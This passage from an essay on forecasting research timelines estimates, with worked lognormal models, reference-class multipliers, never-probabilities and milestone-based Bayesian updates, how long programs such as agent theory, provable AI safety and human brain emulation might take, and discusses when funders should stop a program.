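Two or three reference classes are usually enough. Railways have plenty of data and a median multiplier of 1.2, but few steps in agent theory resemble building a railway. Research programs are a closer match, but there are fewer of them. Six have multipliers of 0.83 (the genome), 0.95 (Apollo), 2.0 (Webb, from its 2005 plan), 2.2 (Hubble's launch), 2.2 (ITER's main experiments, if the latest plan holds) and 4 (ignition at NIF). The median is 2.1, which may be too low for an obscure theory because all six programs are famous and five have succeeded.

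Mathematical conjectures are another possible reference class. Using them doesn't require a stated completion date, because their record gives a yearly chance of success, which was about 1 percent before AI changed the pace.

Equal weights are simple and hard to manipulate. Weights based on similarity use more information, but a forecaster can adjust them until the answer looks right. Cantarelli and colleagues describe one method that takes the weights from experts' judgement and another that takes them from data on past cost deviations, which researchers have barely tested. Whatever the weights, averaging the final probabilities is better than averaging the multipliers, because an average multiplier hides how much the classes differ.

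The agent-theory example uses the research programs alone and rounds their multiplier to 2.

### The multiplier, the spread and the model

Multiplying 8 years by 2 gives a median of 16 years if the program works. The full model is

P(done within t years) = (1 − q) × Φ((ln t − ln m) / σ).

- t is the number of years from the start.
- q is the never-probability.
- m is the median duration if the program works.
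- σ (sigma) is the spread, which sets how far the actual duration is likely to fall from m.
- ln is the natural logarithm.
- Φ (phi) converts a number of standard deviations into a probability, using the normal bell curve. Φ(0) is 0.5, and Φ(−1) is about 0.16.

This is a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the duration follows a bell curve. It suits durations because they can't be negative and delays tend to compound. Under this model, a program is as likely to take more than twice the median as less than half of it. The model's weakness is that it can understate the chance of very long durations. With a σ of 0.8, it gives a 4 percent chance of taking more than four times the median, whereas a Pareto tail with an exponent of 1, starting at the median, gives 12.5 percent.

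A forecaster can estimate σ from the 50th and 80th percentiles of a reference class:

σ = ln(80th percentile / 50th percentile) / 0.84.

The railways' percentiles of 1.20 and 1.61 give a σ of 0.35. The conjectures' 80th percentile is 2.3 times their median, which gives a σ of about 1.0. Agent theory should be closer to the conjectures, so the example uses 0.8. With that σ, about two-thirds of successful programs would take between 7 and 36 years.

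### Correcting only once

A multiplier based on past overruns already includes the effects of optimism, selection and any misrepresentation in those projects. If a forecaster doubles the eight-year estimate and then adds 60 percent because funders pick optimistic teams, the median becomes 25.6 years and counts much of the selection effect twice. A further correction for selection makes sense only if the funder chose this program from a much larger or noisier field than the projects in the reference class came from.

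Lengthening a date that the proponent has already lengthened is the same mistake. The better-than-even odds in *The Plan − 2022 Update* already allowed for the planning fallacy. If someone assumed the plan would take 12.5 years, the middle of Wentworth's 10-to-15-year window for AGI, and then doubled that, they would get 25 years. Either mistake would cut the chance of success within ten years from 14 percent to about 6 percent.

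The probability that the project never finishes is a separate correction from the overrun multiplier, as long as the multiplier comes only from completed projects. If the forecaster had included abandoned projects in the multiplier by counting them as very late, the two corrections would partly overlap.

### The never-probability

q can cover only the chance that the goal is impossible, or it can also include the chance that people give up, lose funding or change the goal. The broader definition is more useful to a funder and is supported by at least some data. Fox remembered that 40 percent of textbook teams never finished. Of the six alignment programs whose schedules appeared earlier, four were abandoned or lost their original goal within about three years. The example uses a q of 0.5, which is between those two rates. Both rates are weak evidence, and somebody else might later reach a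 goal that one team gave up.

### The agent-theory estimate in full

With m = 16, σ = 0.8 and q = 0.5, the chance of finishing within ten years is

0.5 × Φ((2.303 − 2.773) / 0.8) = 0.5 × Φ(−0.59) = 0.5 × 0.28 = 14 percent.

For 20 years it is

0.5 × Φ((2.996 − 2.773) / 0.8) = 0.5 × Φ(0.28) = 0.5 × 0.61 = about 30 percent.

AI help divides m by the overall speed-up. If AI does 40 percent of the work five times as fast, the whole program runs 1.47 times as fast, m falls to 10.9 years, and the ten-year figure rises to about 23 percent. If AI does 80 percent of the work at that speed, m falls to 5.8 years and the ten-year figure rises to about 38 percent. The lower share fits John Wentworth's view that human understanding will remain the main bottleneck. The higher share brings the median below the team's estimate of eight years, so anyone who chooses it needs good evidence that AI can both produce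 and judge ideas.

A forecaster who can't decide between the cases should average their probabilities. Giving equal weight to no speed-up, the 40 percent case and the 80 percent case produces a ten-year probability of 25 percent.

The result is most useful as several quantiles. Without AI help, this program has a 10 percent chance of finishing within 8 years, 25 percent within 16 and 40 percent within 31. The chance never reaches 50 percent, so the 16-year median, which covers only the cases where the program finishes, is misleading on its own.

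Cost and schedule analysts draw such quantiles as a curve of probability against date. GAO made one for a US Department of Veterans Affairs construction project due in August 2011. According to GAO's *Conducting a Schedule Risk Analysis*, the curve showed less than a 1 percent chance of completion by 20 October. The department accepted the work on 14 December, between the curve's 5th and 10th percentiles. GAO was right to predict a delay but may have overestimated how long it would be.

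### Provable safety at two stages

For provable safety, the estimate depends heavily on which stage you choose. Safeguarded AI began with a modest goal, a gatekeeper working in one domain such as an electricity grid, and its original plan allowed four years. Much of the work is engineering and some is research, so it is reasonable to weight the railways and the research programs equally. Averaging the logarithms of 1.2 and 2.1 gives a multiplier of about 1.6, and so a median of 6.4 years. Averaging probabilities would be slightly better, but averaging logarithms keeps the example short. A σ of 0.6 lies between the values for the railways and the conjectures, and Fox's 40 percent serves as q because nothing known makes the goal impossible.

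The full goal is a proof that covers a general-purpose AI system in open-ended settings. ARIA's original thesis suggested ten years if its program succeeded. Doubling this gives a median of 20 years. The core idea is unsettled, so σ is 1.0, as for the conjectures. q is 0.7 because harm has no agreed definition and because it may be impossible to build a usable model of people and institutions that is accurate enough for a proof to mean much.

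Davidad's plan already relied on AI models to help write the world model, so dividing by the whole AI speed-up would count that help twice. But because AI has advanced faster than davidad expected, the estimates still divide by the smaller speed-up of 1.47. They don't use the whole speed-up, even though AI can now do most of the proof-writing.

### Human brain emulation

The goal here is a full-scale model of a generic human brain that learns. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes modelling the human brain as still out of reach. Schons's optimistic and conditional date, the late 2040s, is about 22 years away. Doubling that gives a median of 44 years, or about 2070. The added 22 years are near the low end of the extra 20 to 50 years that Schons allows, so doubling an estimate that already includes that extra time would count the delay twice.

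Mapping resembles engineering, but learning and the activity of large brains are still research problems, so a σ of 0.6 seems reasonable. To help estimate q, *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed neuroscientists on how likely it was that an emulation could in theory reproduce an animal's long-term memories, given a complete structural map and recordings from the same brain. The median answer was 62 percent, or 40 percent if the recordings came only from other animals of the species. Emulating a generic brain is easier because it doesn't require any individual's memories, but the survey question ignored cost and engineering, so a q of 0.4 is a compromise.

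Brain emulation also has a minimum serial time, L, that AI like today's can't remove. Five years is a rough minimum: three for a small-brain emulation at Schons's fastest pace, one for scanning a human brain, and one for preparing tissue and testing the process on a mouse. The real minimum may be longer, because the field relies on hands-on skills that, as Schons notes, take years or decades to acquire. For t greater than L, the model becomes

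P(done within t years) = (1 − q) × Φ((ln(t − L) − ln(m − L)) / σ).

AI then shortens only m − L, which is 39 years here. The minimum makes a large difference when AI helps a lot. If AI speeds up 80 percent of the remaining work fivefold, the ten-year figure is 3 percent with the minimum and 13 percent without it.

The table compares the estimates. "With AI" means that AI speeds up 40 percent of the work fivefold.

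| Goal | Stated years | m | σ | q | Within 10 years | With AI | Within 20 years | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent theory that works in practice | 8 | 16 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 14% | 23% | 30% | 39% |
| Gatekeeper in one domain | 4 | 6.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 46% | 55% | 58% | 60% |
| Proof for a general-purpose AI | 10 | 20 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 7% | 11% | 15% | 20% |
| Human brain emulation | 22 | 44 | 0.6 | 0.4 | Under 1% | Under 1% | 3% | 10% |

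None of these figures accounts for AI far more capable than people, which might emulate a brain in about a year. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20 percent chance that such AI arrives within eight years and that someone uses it to work on emulation. That adds as much as 0.2 × 0.6, or 12 percentage points, to the ten-year figure for emulation. The forecast for emulation then depends almost entirely on the forecast for AI.

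### Which inputs matter most

This table changes one input at a time in the agent-theory example, starting from the case without AI help.

| Input | Values tried | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier | 4 to 1.2 | 4% to 26% | 14% to 41% | 36% to 49% |
| Never-probability | 0.8 to 0.3 | 6% to 19% | 12% to 43% | 18% to 65% |
| Share of work AI speeds up fivefold | None to 80 percent | 14% to 38% | 30% to 47% | 46% to 50% |
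| Spread | 0.35 to 1.0 | 4% to 16% | 37% to 29% | 50% to 44% |

Over ten years, the estimate depends mostly on the multiplier and AI's share. Over 50 years, a program that can work will probably have done so, so nearly all the uncertainty is in q. A funder who expects powerful AI soon should therefore investigate what limits the speed of the work, while a more patient funder should look for reasons it could never succeed.

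A wider spread makes both very early and very late success more likely, so it raises the ten-year figure but lowers the others. Using the conjectures as the reference class, with their rate of 1 percent a year and the same q, would give a ten-year figure of 5 percent. Giving that class a quarter of the weight lowers the estimate from 14 to 12 percent.

### Adding up the steps instead

Another method is to estimate how long each step will take and have a computer draw thousands of random durations. This shows which step causes the delay, and it suits programs whose steps people can list. But *Will We Hit a Wall?* (Alstott, 2014) points out that most forecasts of brain emulation consider only a fraction of the technologies it requires. Any of the omitted technologies could delay the whole project.

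The usual technical mistake is to treat the steps as independent. Suppose ten consecutive steps each take 2 years on average, with a standard deviation of 1 year. The total averages 20 years whether or not the steps are independent. If they are independent, the total has a standard deviation of √10, or 3.2 years, and an 80th percentile of about 22.7 years. If every pair of steps has a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation is 7.4 years and the 80th percentile is about 26.2 years.

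Steps tend to run late together because they share a team, a budget and an optimistic planner. The National Academy of Construction's *An Overview of Correlation* explains that if the steps are assumed to be uncorrelated, the relative range shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of steps n grows. A planner could therefore make a forecast look more certain by dividing the work into smaller steps. GAO notes that correlation matters little near the average but a good deal at the 80th percentile. GAO's *Correlation between Cost Elements* warns that ignoring correlation creates a false sense of confidence.

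When parts proceed in parallel, correlation between their finish times can bring the expected finish of the whole project forward. The three independent parts in the earlier brain-emulation example had a 12.5 percent chance of all being ready by 2045. If they always succeeded or failed together, the chance would be 50 percent.

Sandberg's simulation of brain emulation includes some correlation between scanning and neuroscience because both start on the same date, drawn from the next 30 years. Scanning then takes about ten years on average, while the time for neuroscience varies much more. Sandberg suggests a better model would also let good scans speed up neuroscience.

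The reference-class method has a slight advantage over simulation in construction studies. Cantarelli and colleagues cite two comparisons in which it forecast costs more accurately, one using a single construction project and the other using transport projects in Britain and the United States. The advantage depended on having very similar past projects, which moonshots lack. It is sensible to try both methods and investigate any large gap between their estimates.

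### Asking experts or a crowd

Surveys can reach people who have no stake in a program. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked neuroscientists when someone would first emulate a member of each of three species. They received responses from 312, most of whom finished the survey.

| Species | 10 percent chance by | 50 percent chance by | 90 percent chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
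| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

These are medians of the individual answers. Only 7 to 12 percent of the people invited responded, and respondents chose from a short list of years that jumped from 2095 to 2125. The survey's definition also required behaviour indistinguishable from that of the original brain, which is a harder goal than a generic human brain.

Forecasting platforms let anyone make predictions and update them. In a 2025 snapshot of Metaculus' *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019), 173 forecasters gave a central date of November 2073. Metaculus' *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016) showed the same forecast with a range of 2042 to 2207. Platforms can reward accuracy on questions that resolve soon, but few of these forecasters will be alive when this one is scored.

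The gap between Sandberg's median of 2064 and the neuroscientists' 2125 is smaller than it looks, because Sandberg's date assumes that emulation eventually arrives, whereas the neuroscientists could answer "never". The worked estimate without AI help has a median of about 2070 if emulation works. Once q, the probability that it works, is included, the chance that emulation has arrived does not reach 50 percent until about 2101.

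### How accurate are long-range technology forecasts?

Some evidence exists on forecasts made decades ahead, but it is hard to interpret. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, checked 435 forecasts made at least ten years ahead, on subjects from population to spacecraft. A forecast counted as successful if its timing was off by no more than 30 percent of the predicted wait, so a 20-year forecast could be up to six years early or late. Technology forecasts succeeded 37 percent of the time. Across all subjects, forecasts that extended numerical trends succeeded 48 percent of the time, and those based on expert opinion 16 percent. But nearly all the expert forecasts came from one RAND study published in 1964, so the comparison is weak evidence about experts in general.

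Mullins found no tendency for forecasts to be too early or too late, which seems to contradict the planning fallacy. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, 2013) reports the same balance. But Mullins's timing error includes only events that had happened, so only 236 of the 423 forecasts had a date to compare. This can mislead, because the average leaves out forecasts that were running late or would never come true. Only 19 of the 58 expert forecasts had come true, and those events happened six years earlier than predicted on average. Most of the forecasts also concerned the world at large, not the forecasters' own projects.

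Researchers disagree about whether forecasts become less accurate the further ahead they look. Mullins found success rates of 33 to 37 percent whether the forecast looked ten years ahead or more than 20. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that in Fye's earlier study, the rate fell from about 38 percent for forecasts of up to ten years to 14 percent for longer ones.

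These rates offer a rough check on the agent-theory inputs. With a σ of 0.8 and a q of 0.5, even if a forecaster named the correct median, the actual wait would fall within 30 percent of the predicted wait only 15 percent of the time. That is close to the 14 percent for Fye's long-range forecasts and the 16 percent for Mullins's experts. The match suggests that the inputs aren't unreasonably pessimistic, but it doesn't prove them right, because other combinations would give the same rate.

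Kott and Perconti reached a more hopeful conclusion from 81 forecasts, made mostly in the 1990s, of military technology for about 2020. Army scientists scored each forecast from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.76 in the paper's journal version. The test was generous, because a technology counted if any country had a qualified prototype by 2020, however early it had appeared, and the scientists could give partial credit. Forecasts about information technology did significantly better than those about physical systems. If that pattern holds for alignment research, forecast dates for software verification should be more reliable than those for brain scanning.

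Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains why the funder, which had commissioned Mullins's study, found it hard to learn much from such records. Many old forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 predicted "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 without defining "reliable". Forecasters rarely stated how confident they were, and there was usually no simple alternative method to compare their forecasts with. Open Philanthropy was also unconvinced by the random guesses that Fye and Mullins used for comparison. Anyone who estimates a moonshot's maturation time can avoid the first two problems by writing down the exact stage, the probabilities and the date of the forecast.

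## Revising the estimate while the program runs

In the worked example, the agent-theory team planned to take eight years, and the forecaster doubled that to a median of 16 years if the program works. Once the program starts, each milestone the team meets or misses is evidence about the work that remains.

### What a milestone should change

A forecaster should compare milestones with the corrected forecast, not with the team's plan. The team allows three years for the core theory and five for making it work in practice. With a multiplier of 2, the forecaster expects the theory in year 6 and the finished program in year 16. If the theory arrives in year 6, the team is three years behind its plan, but the forecaster can keep the 16-year forecast.

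If the theory arrives much earlier or later, the forecast for the remaining work should change too, because steps in the same program tend to run late together. A simple correction is

new multiplier = M × (A / M)^r,

where M is the multiplier the forecaster expected, A is the finished step's actual multiplier, and r is the correlation between the steps' delays, measured on a logarithmic scale. The table uses an M of 2 and an r of 0.5, which is a guess.

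| Core theory arrives | Actual multiplier | New multiplier for the rest | Expected finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 3 | 1 | 1.4 | Year 10 |
| Year 6 | 2 | 2 | Year 16 |
| Year 12 | 4 | 2.8 | Year 26 |

A team that finished the theory in year 12 might keep its original estimate of five years for the remaining work and announce that it will finish in year 17. That would assume the first delay was bad luck and is no evidence about how long the next step will take.

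A milestone should also change the never-probability, which was 50 percent in the example. Half of the programs that can work would have the core theory by year 6. Suppose 10 percent of the programs that will never reach their goal would have it too, since a theory can be correct but useless for AI systems. If the team misses the milestone, Bayes' rule gives a new never-probability of

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 64 percent.

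If the team meets the harder milestone, the probability that the program never succeeds falls to 17 percent. Meeting an easy milestone is much less informative. If 95 percent of workable programs and 90 percent of doomed ones would meet it, meeting it lowers that probability only from 50 to 49 percent.

### How much longer a late program needs

Suppose the durations of some kind of project follow a normal distribution, with an average of eight years and a standard deviation of one year. This distribution has a thin tail, so very late projects are extremely rare, and the expected time remaining shrinks the longer a project runs. A project still unfinished at year 8 needs about ten more months on average, and one still unfinished at year 10 needs between four and five.

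With a Pareto tail, the opposite happens. If a program has already run for t years, the probability that it needs at least x more is (t / (t + x))^α, and the average remaining time is

t / (α − 1), for α above 1,

as Petrov derives step by step. With an α of 2, a program unfinished at year 10 needs ten more years on average, and one unfinished at year 20 needs another 20. The median is shorter, at about four more years from year 10, because a few extremely long programs raise the average.

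When α is 1 or less, the average remaining time is infinite, like the average overrun, because extreme cases keep adding to it without limit. The median is still finite, and for a program at year 10 with an α of 1, it is another ten years.

The best data on α come from software. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, fitted a curve to the schedule overruns of 962 IT projects. Their exponent corresponds to an α of 2.3 in this formula, so a late project needs, on average, about another 77 percent of the time it has already taken. For costs, α is 1.3, so schedule overruns seem to have thinner tails than cost overruns.

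Vazquez (2023), in *Emerge of scaling in project schedules*, derived an α of 1 for construction delays. But the same model gives most of the projects studied a 95 percent chance of finishing at least about ten years late, which is hard to reconcile with railways that typically overran by 20 percent.

Nassim Taleb's book *The Black Swan* has a more dramatic example, which *Project delays and Extremistan* (2010) quotes. A project originally expected to take 79 days is expected to need 25 more if it is unfinished on day 79, and 149 more if it is unfinished on day 119. *the character of prediction errors* (2013) quotes the rest of the passage, in which a project unfinished on day 600 is expected to need another 1,590 days. These numbers roughly fit the formula if time is counted from around day 71 and α is about 1.3, which means a much fatter tail than the IT schedules have.

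All these formulas use only the time that has passed. *The longer it has taken, the longer it will take* advises forecasters to use information about finished pieces if they have it. ITER's count of installed modules is an example.

### Years without a result

Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, asked people to imagine looking for a letter that had an 80 percent chance of being in one of a desk's eight drawers. After seven empty drawers, the chance that the letter is in the desk has fallen to one in three. But the chance of finding it in the next drawer has risen from 10 percent to one in three, because only one drawer is left.

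A research program behaves similarly. If q is the never-probability at the start and F(t) is the probability that a workable program would have finished by year t, then after t years without success the never-probability is

q / (q + (1 − q) × (1 − F(t))).

The table applies this to the agent-theory example, with no AI help and no information except that the program has not finished.

| Years without success | Never-probability | Chance of success in the next ten years | Median remaining time if it works |
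|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 14% | 16 years |
| 5 | 52% | 20% | 12 years |
| 10 | 58% | 19% | 11 years |
| 20 | 72% | 13% | 12 years |
| 30 | 82% | 7% | 13 years |

Five years without success is only weak evidence that a program will never succeed, because few workable programs would have finished by then. The probability that it will never succeed rises to 64 percent if it still lacks the core theory in year 6, but only to 53 percent if the funder knows only that it hasn't finished. Intermediate milestones therefore let a funder learn much sooner whether a program is likely to succeed.

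People are bad at this kind of update. Only 12 of Falk's 61 participants saw that the overall chance falls while the chance for the next drawer rises, and none calculated the numbers correctly. When the researchers redrew the desk with ten drawers, two of them locked, 18 of 54 new participants answered correctly, but none of them then solved an equivalent problem about waiting for a bus that might not be running. Waiting for a research result is more like waiting for the bus, so calculating is safer than relying on intuition.

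### Signs of trouble

Some problems show up before a final deadline passes. Each of the signs below can also have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | How it shows | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Theory moves faster than application | Theorems arrive early while demonstrations slip | The demonstrations need a theorem that is still missing |
| No small prototype | Years of papers, but no toy version that anyone can run | The idea only works at a larger scale |
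| Easier milestones | The new milestones are ones that a doomed program would also meet | The old milestones measured the wrong thing |
| A receding end date | Each year, the finish moves about a year later | The promised money did not arrive |
| A narrower goal with no new date for the old one | The team finishes "on time" with a smaller result | The funder needed something sooner |

Wentworth himself called theory getting ahead of practice a potential red flag in *The Plan − 2022 Update*, and Segerie's main worry about davidad's plan was that it lacked a prototype. A prototype is most useful if supporters expect it to work and critics expect it to fail, because one side then has to change its estimate.

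A forecaster can calculate a program's slip rate by dividing the years its end date has moved by the years that have passed. Between 2006 and 2024, the planned date of ITER's deuterium–tritium experiments moved from about 2021 to 2039, a slip rate of 1. The Webb telescope's launch date slipped at a rate of about 0.9 between 1999 and 2011 but only about 0.3 between 2011 and 2020, and the telescope launched in 2021.

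In construction, a slip rate near 1 suggests that the planners keep making the same mistake, but in research it may result from sound forecasting. In the agent-theory example, the median remaining time is 11 to 13 years at every point from year 5 to year 30, so an honest forecaster would keep moving the completion date back by about a year per year. This becomes a problem when the team describes the program as nearly finished each time.

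### A change of course or a hidden delay

Changing a goal is sound if the team learned something that made the new goal better. If the team still wants the old goal but can't reach it by the promised date, the change hides a delay. Outsiders can usually tell which has happened if the team says what it learned, what will happen to the old goal, and when it expects to reach the new one.

ARIA did well to publish an interview explaining why it had cancelled a phase of Safeguarded AI. In the interview, Davidad named a formally verified firewall as the leading candidate for a new demonstration. But he gave no date for it, so it could not yet serve as a milestone.

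When a goal changes, the forecaster should record the old forecast as unmet and start a new one. Applying the old probability to an easier goal would make the program look more punctual than it was and make its record a less reliable reference for later programs.

### Keeping the estimate honest

A prediction with a date and a probability can be scored, usually with the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Wentworth gave a 40 percent chance that the field would converge on decoding neural networks. It didn't, so the forecast scores 0.16. A 90 percent forecast would have scored 0.81.

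A team can learn very little from one score, but if it makes ten small predictions a year, it can find out within a few years whether the things it calls 80 percent likely happen about 80 percent of the time. The best evidence that people can improve at forecasting comes from a tournament that the US intelligence research agency IARPA began in 2011. Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and their colleagues found that brief training in probability made forecasts more accurate, and so did working in teams. Most of the questions resolved within about a year, so the result is better evidence for scoring a program's short-term milestones than for trusting its final date.

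Outsiders can also help, though perhaps mainly by questioning convenient revisions, since Buehler's observers were no more accurate than the students. For example, a reviewer could have asked Wentworth to justify cutting a year from his estimate after a missed milestone.

A "premortem" is a method from the psychologist Gary Klein in which a team imagines that its program has failed and writes down why. Imagining problems has not reliably improved time estimates, so the exercise is probably more useful for deciding which warning signs to watch and what should make the team stop.

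### When to stop

Kahneman's textbook team carried on despite hearing how often similar teams gave up. A stopping rule written before the work begins makes it harder to continue despite such evidence. DARPA often divides its programs into phases, and a project must pass a test to receive money for the next phase. ARPA-E, a US energy research agency modelled on DARPA, reviews milestones and work plans every quarter, according to ExecutiveGov. Physics Today's *ARPA–E can’t reach the promised land alone* describes how the agency's managers can quickly end a project that isn't progressing.

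Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold 'em*, studied ARPA-E's internal records. ARPA-E staff often modified projects, especially their timelines, and responded more to poor performance than to strong performance. They conclude that this active management can make public research funding more productive if the funder also accepts high risks at the start. The study doesn't compare these projects with similar ones that ARPA-E left alone, so it is better evidence that active management is practical than that it improves results.

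*σ-driven project management* (2022) uses a simple model to work out when to abandon a late project. It assumes that durations are lognormal, that nobody learns anything until the project finishes, and that another project of nearly equal value is always available. Under these assumptions, the best time to give up is when the current project's prospects fall below what they were at the start. That point comes at 72 percent of the estimated time if the spread σ is 1.4, 320 percent if it is 1.0, and 674 percent if it is 0.8.

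For the agent-theory example, with a σ of 0.8 and a median of 16 years, 674 percent of the median would mean waiting 108 years. The wait is this long because the model assumes that every project eventually succeeds. Once the model includes the probability that the project never succeeds, the chance of success in the next ten years falls back to its starting level of 14 percent at about year 18.

A funder with a deadline should stop much earlier. If the results are useful only if they arrive by year 10, the chance of getting them in time falls from 14 percent at the start to 11 percent at year 5 and 5 percent at year 8. The funder could decide in advance to stop at 5 percent, unless a milestone has raised the estimate by then.

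A researcher without a deadline may have good reason to continue. In a classic 1979 model by the economist Martin Weitzman, someone opens boxes of unknown value, and each box reveals nothing about the others, so the search eventually ends. *Never-ending Search for Innovation* (2024) changes that assumption. In its model, a researcher becomes more optimistic about the remaining projects after a failure, much as someone searching a desk has more hope for each remaining drawer after finding one empty, and the best strategy may be never to stop.

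### Do strict milestones punish exploration?

Strict milestones could push researchers toward safe, predictable work. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) cites the economist Gustavo Manso, who argued in 2011 that short-term rewards and firm termination rules suit incremental improvements, while exploring new approaches requires tolerance for failure and a long time to work. Research results are also noisy, so a funder who reacts to every disappointment will cancel some good projects.

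This is a serious objection to milestones that demand success, such as proving a particular theorem by June. But the National Academies also describe an older idea, from Richard Nelson in 1962, of managing uncertain research by what researchers learn rather than by the results they achieve. Thomas Edison's team reportedly ran more than 9,000 unsuccessful battery experiments, which Edison considered useful because they showed what would not work.

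Learning milestones can have dates too. The agent-theory team could promise to find out within 18 months whether several networks trained on the same videos form the same concepts. Either answer would meet the milestone. The team would miss it only by failing to run the experiment or by designing one that could not give a clear answer.

Teams can game these milestones by choosing questions that don't matter. The funder can guard against this by asking the team beforehand how each possible answer would change the estimated probability that the program never reaches its goal. If no answer would change it by more than a percentage point or two, the team should choose a different experiment.
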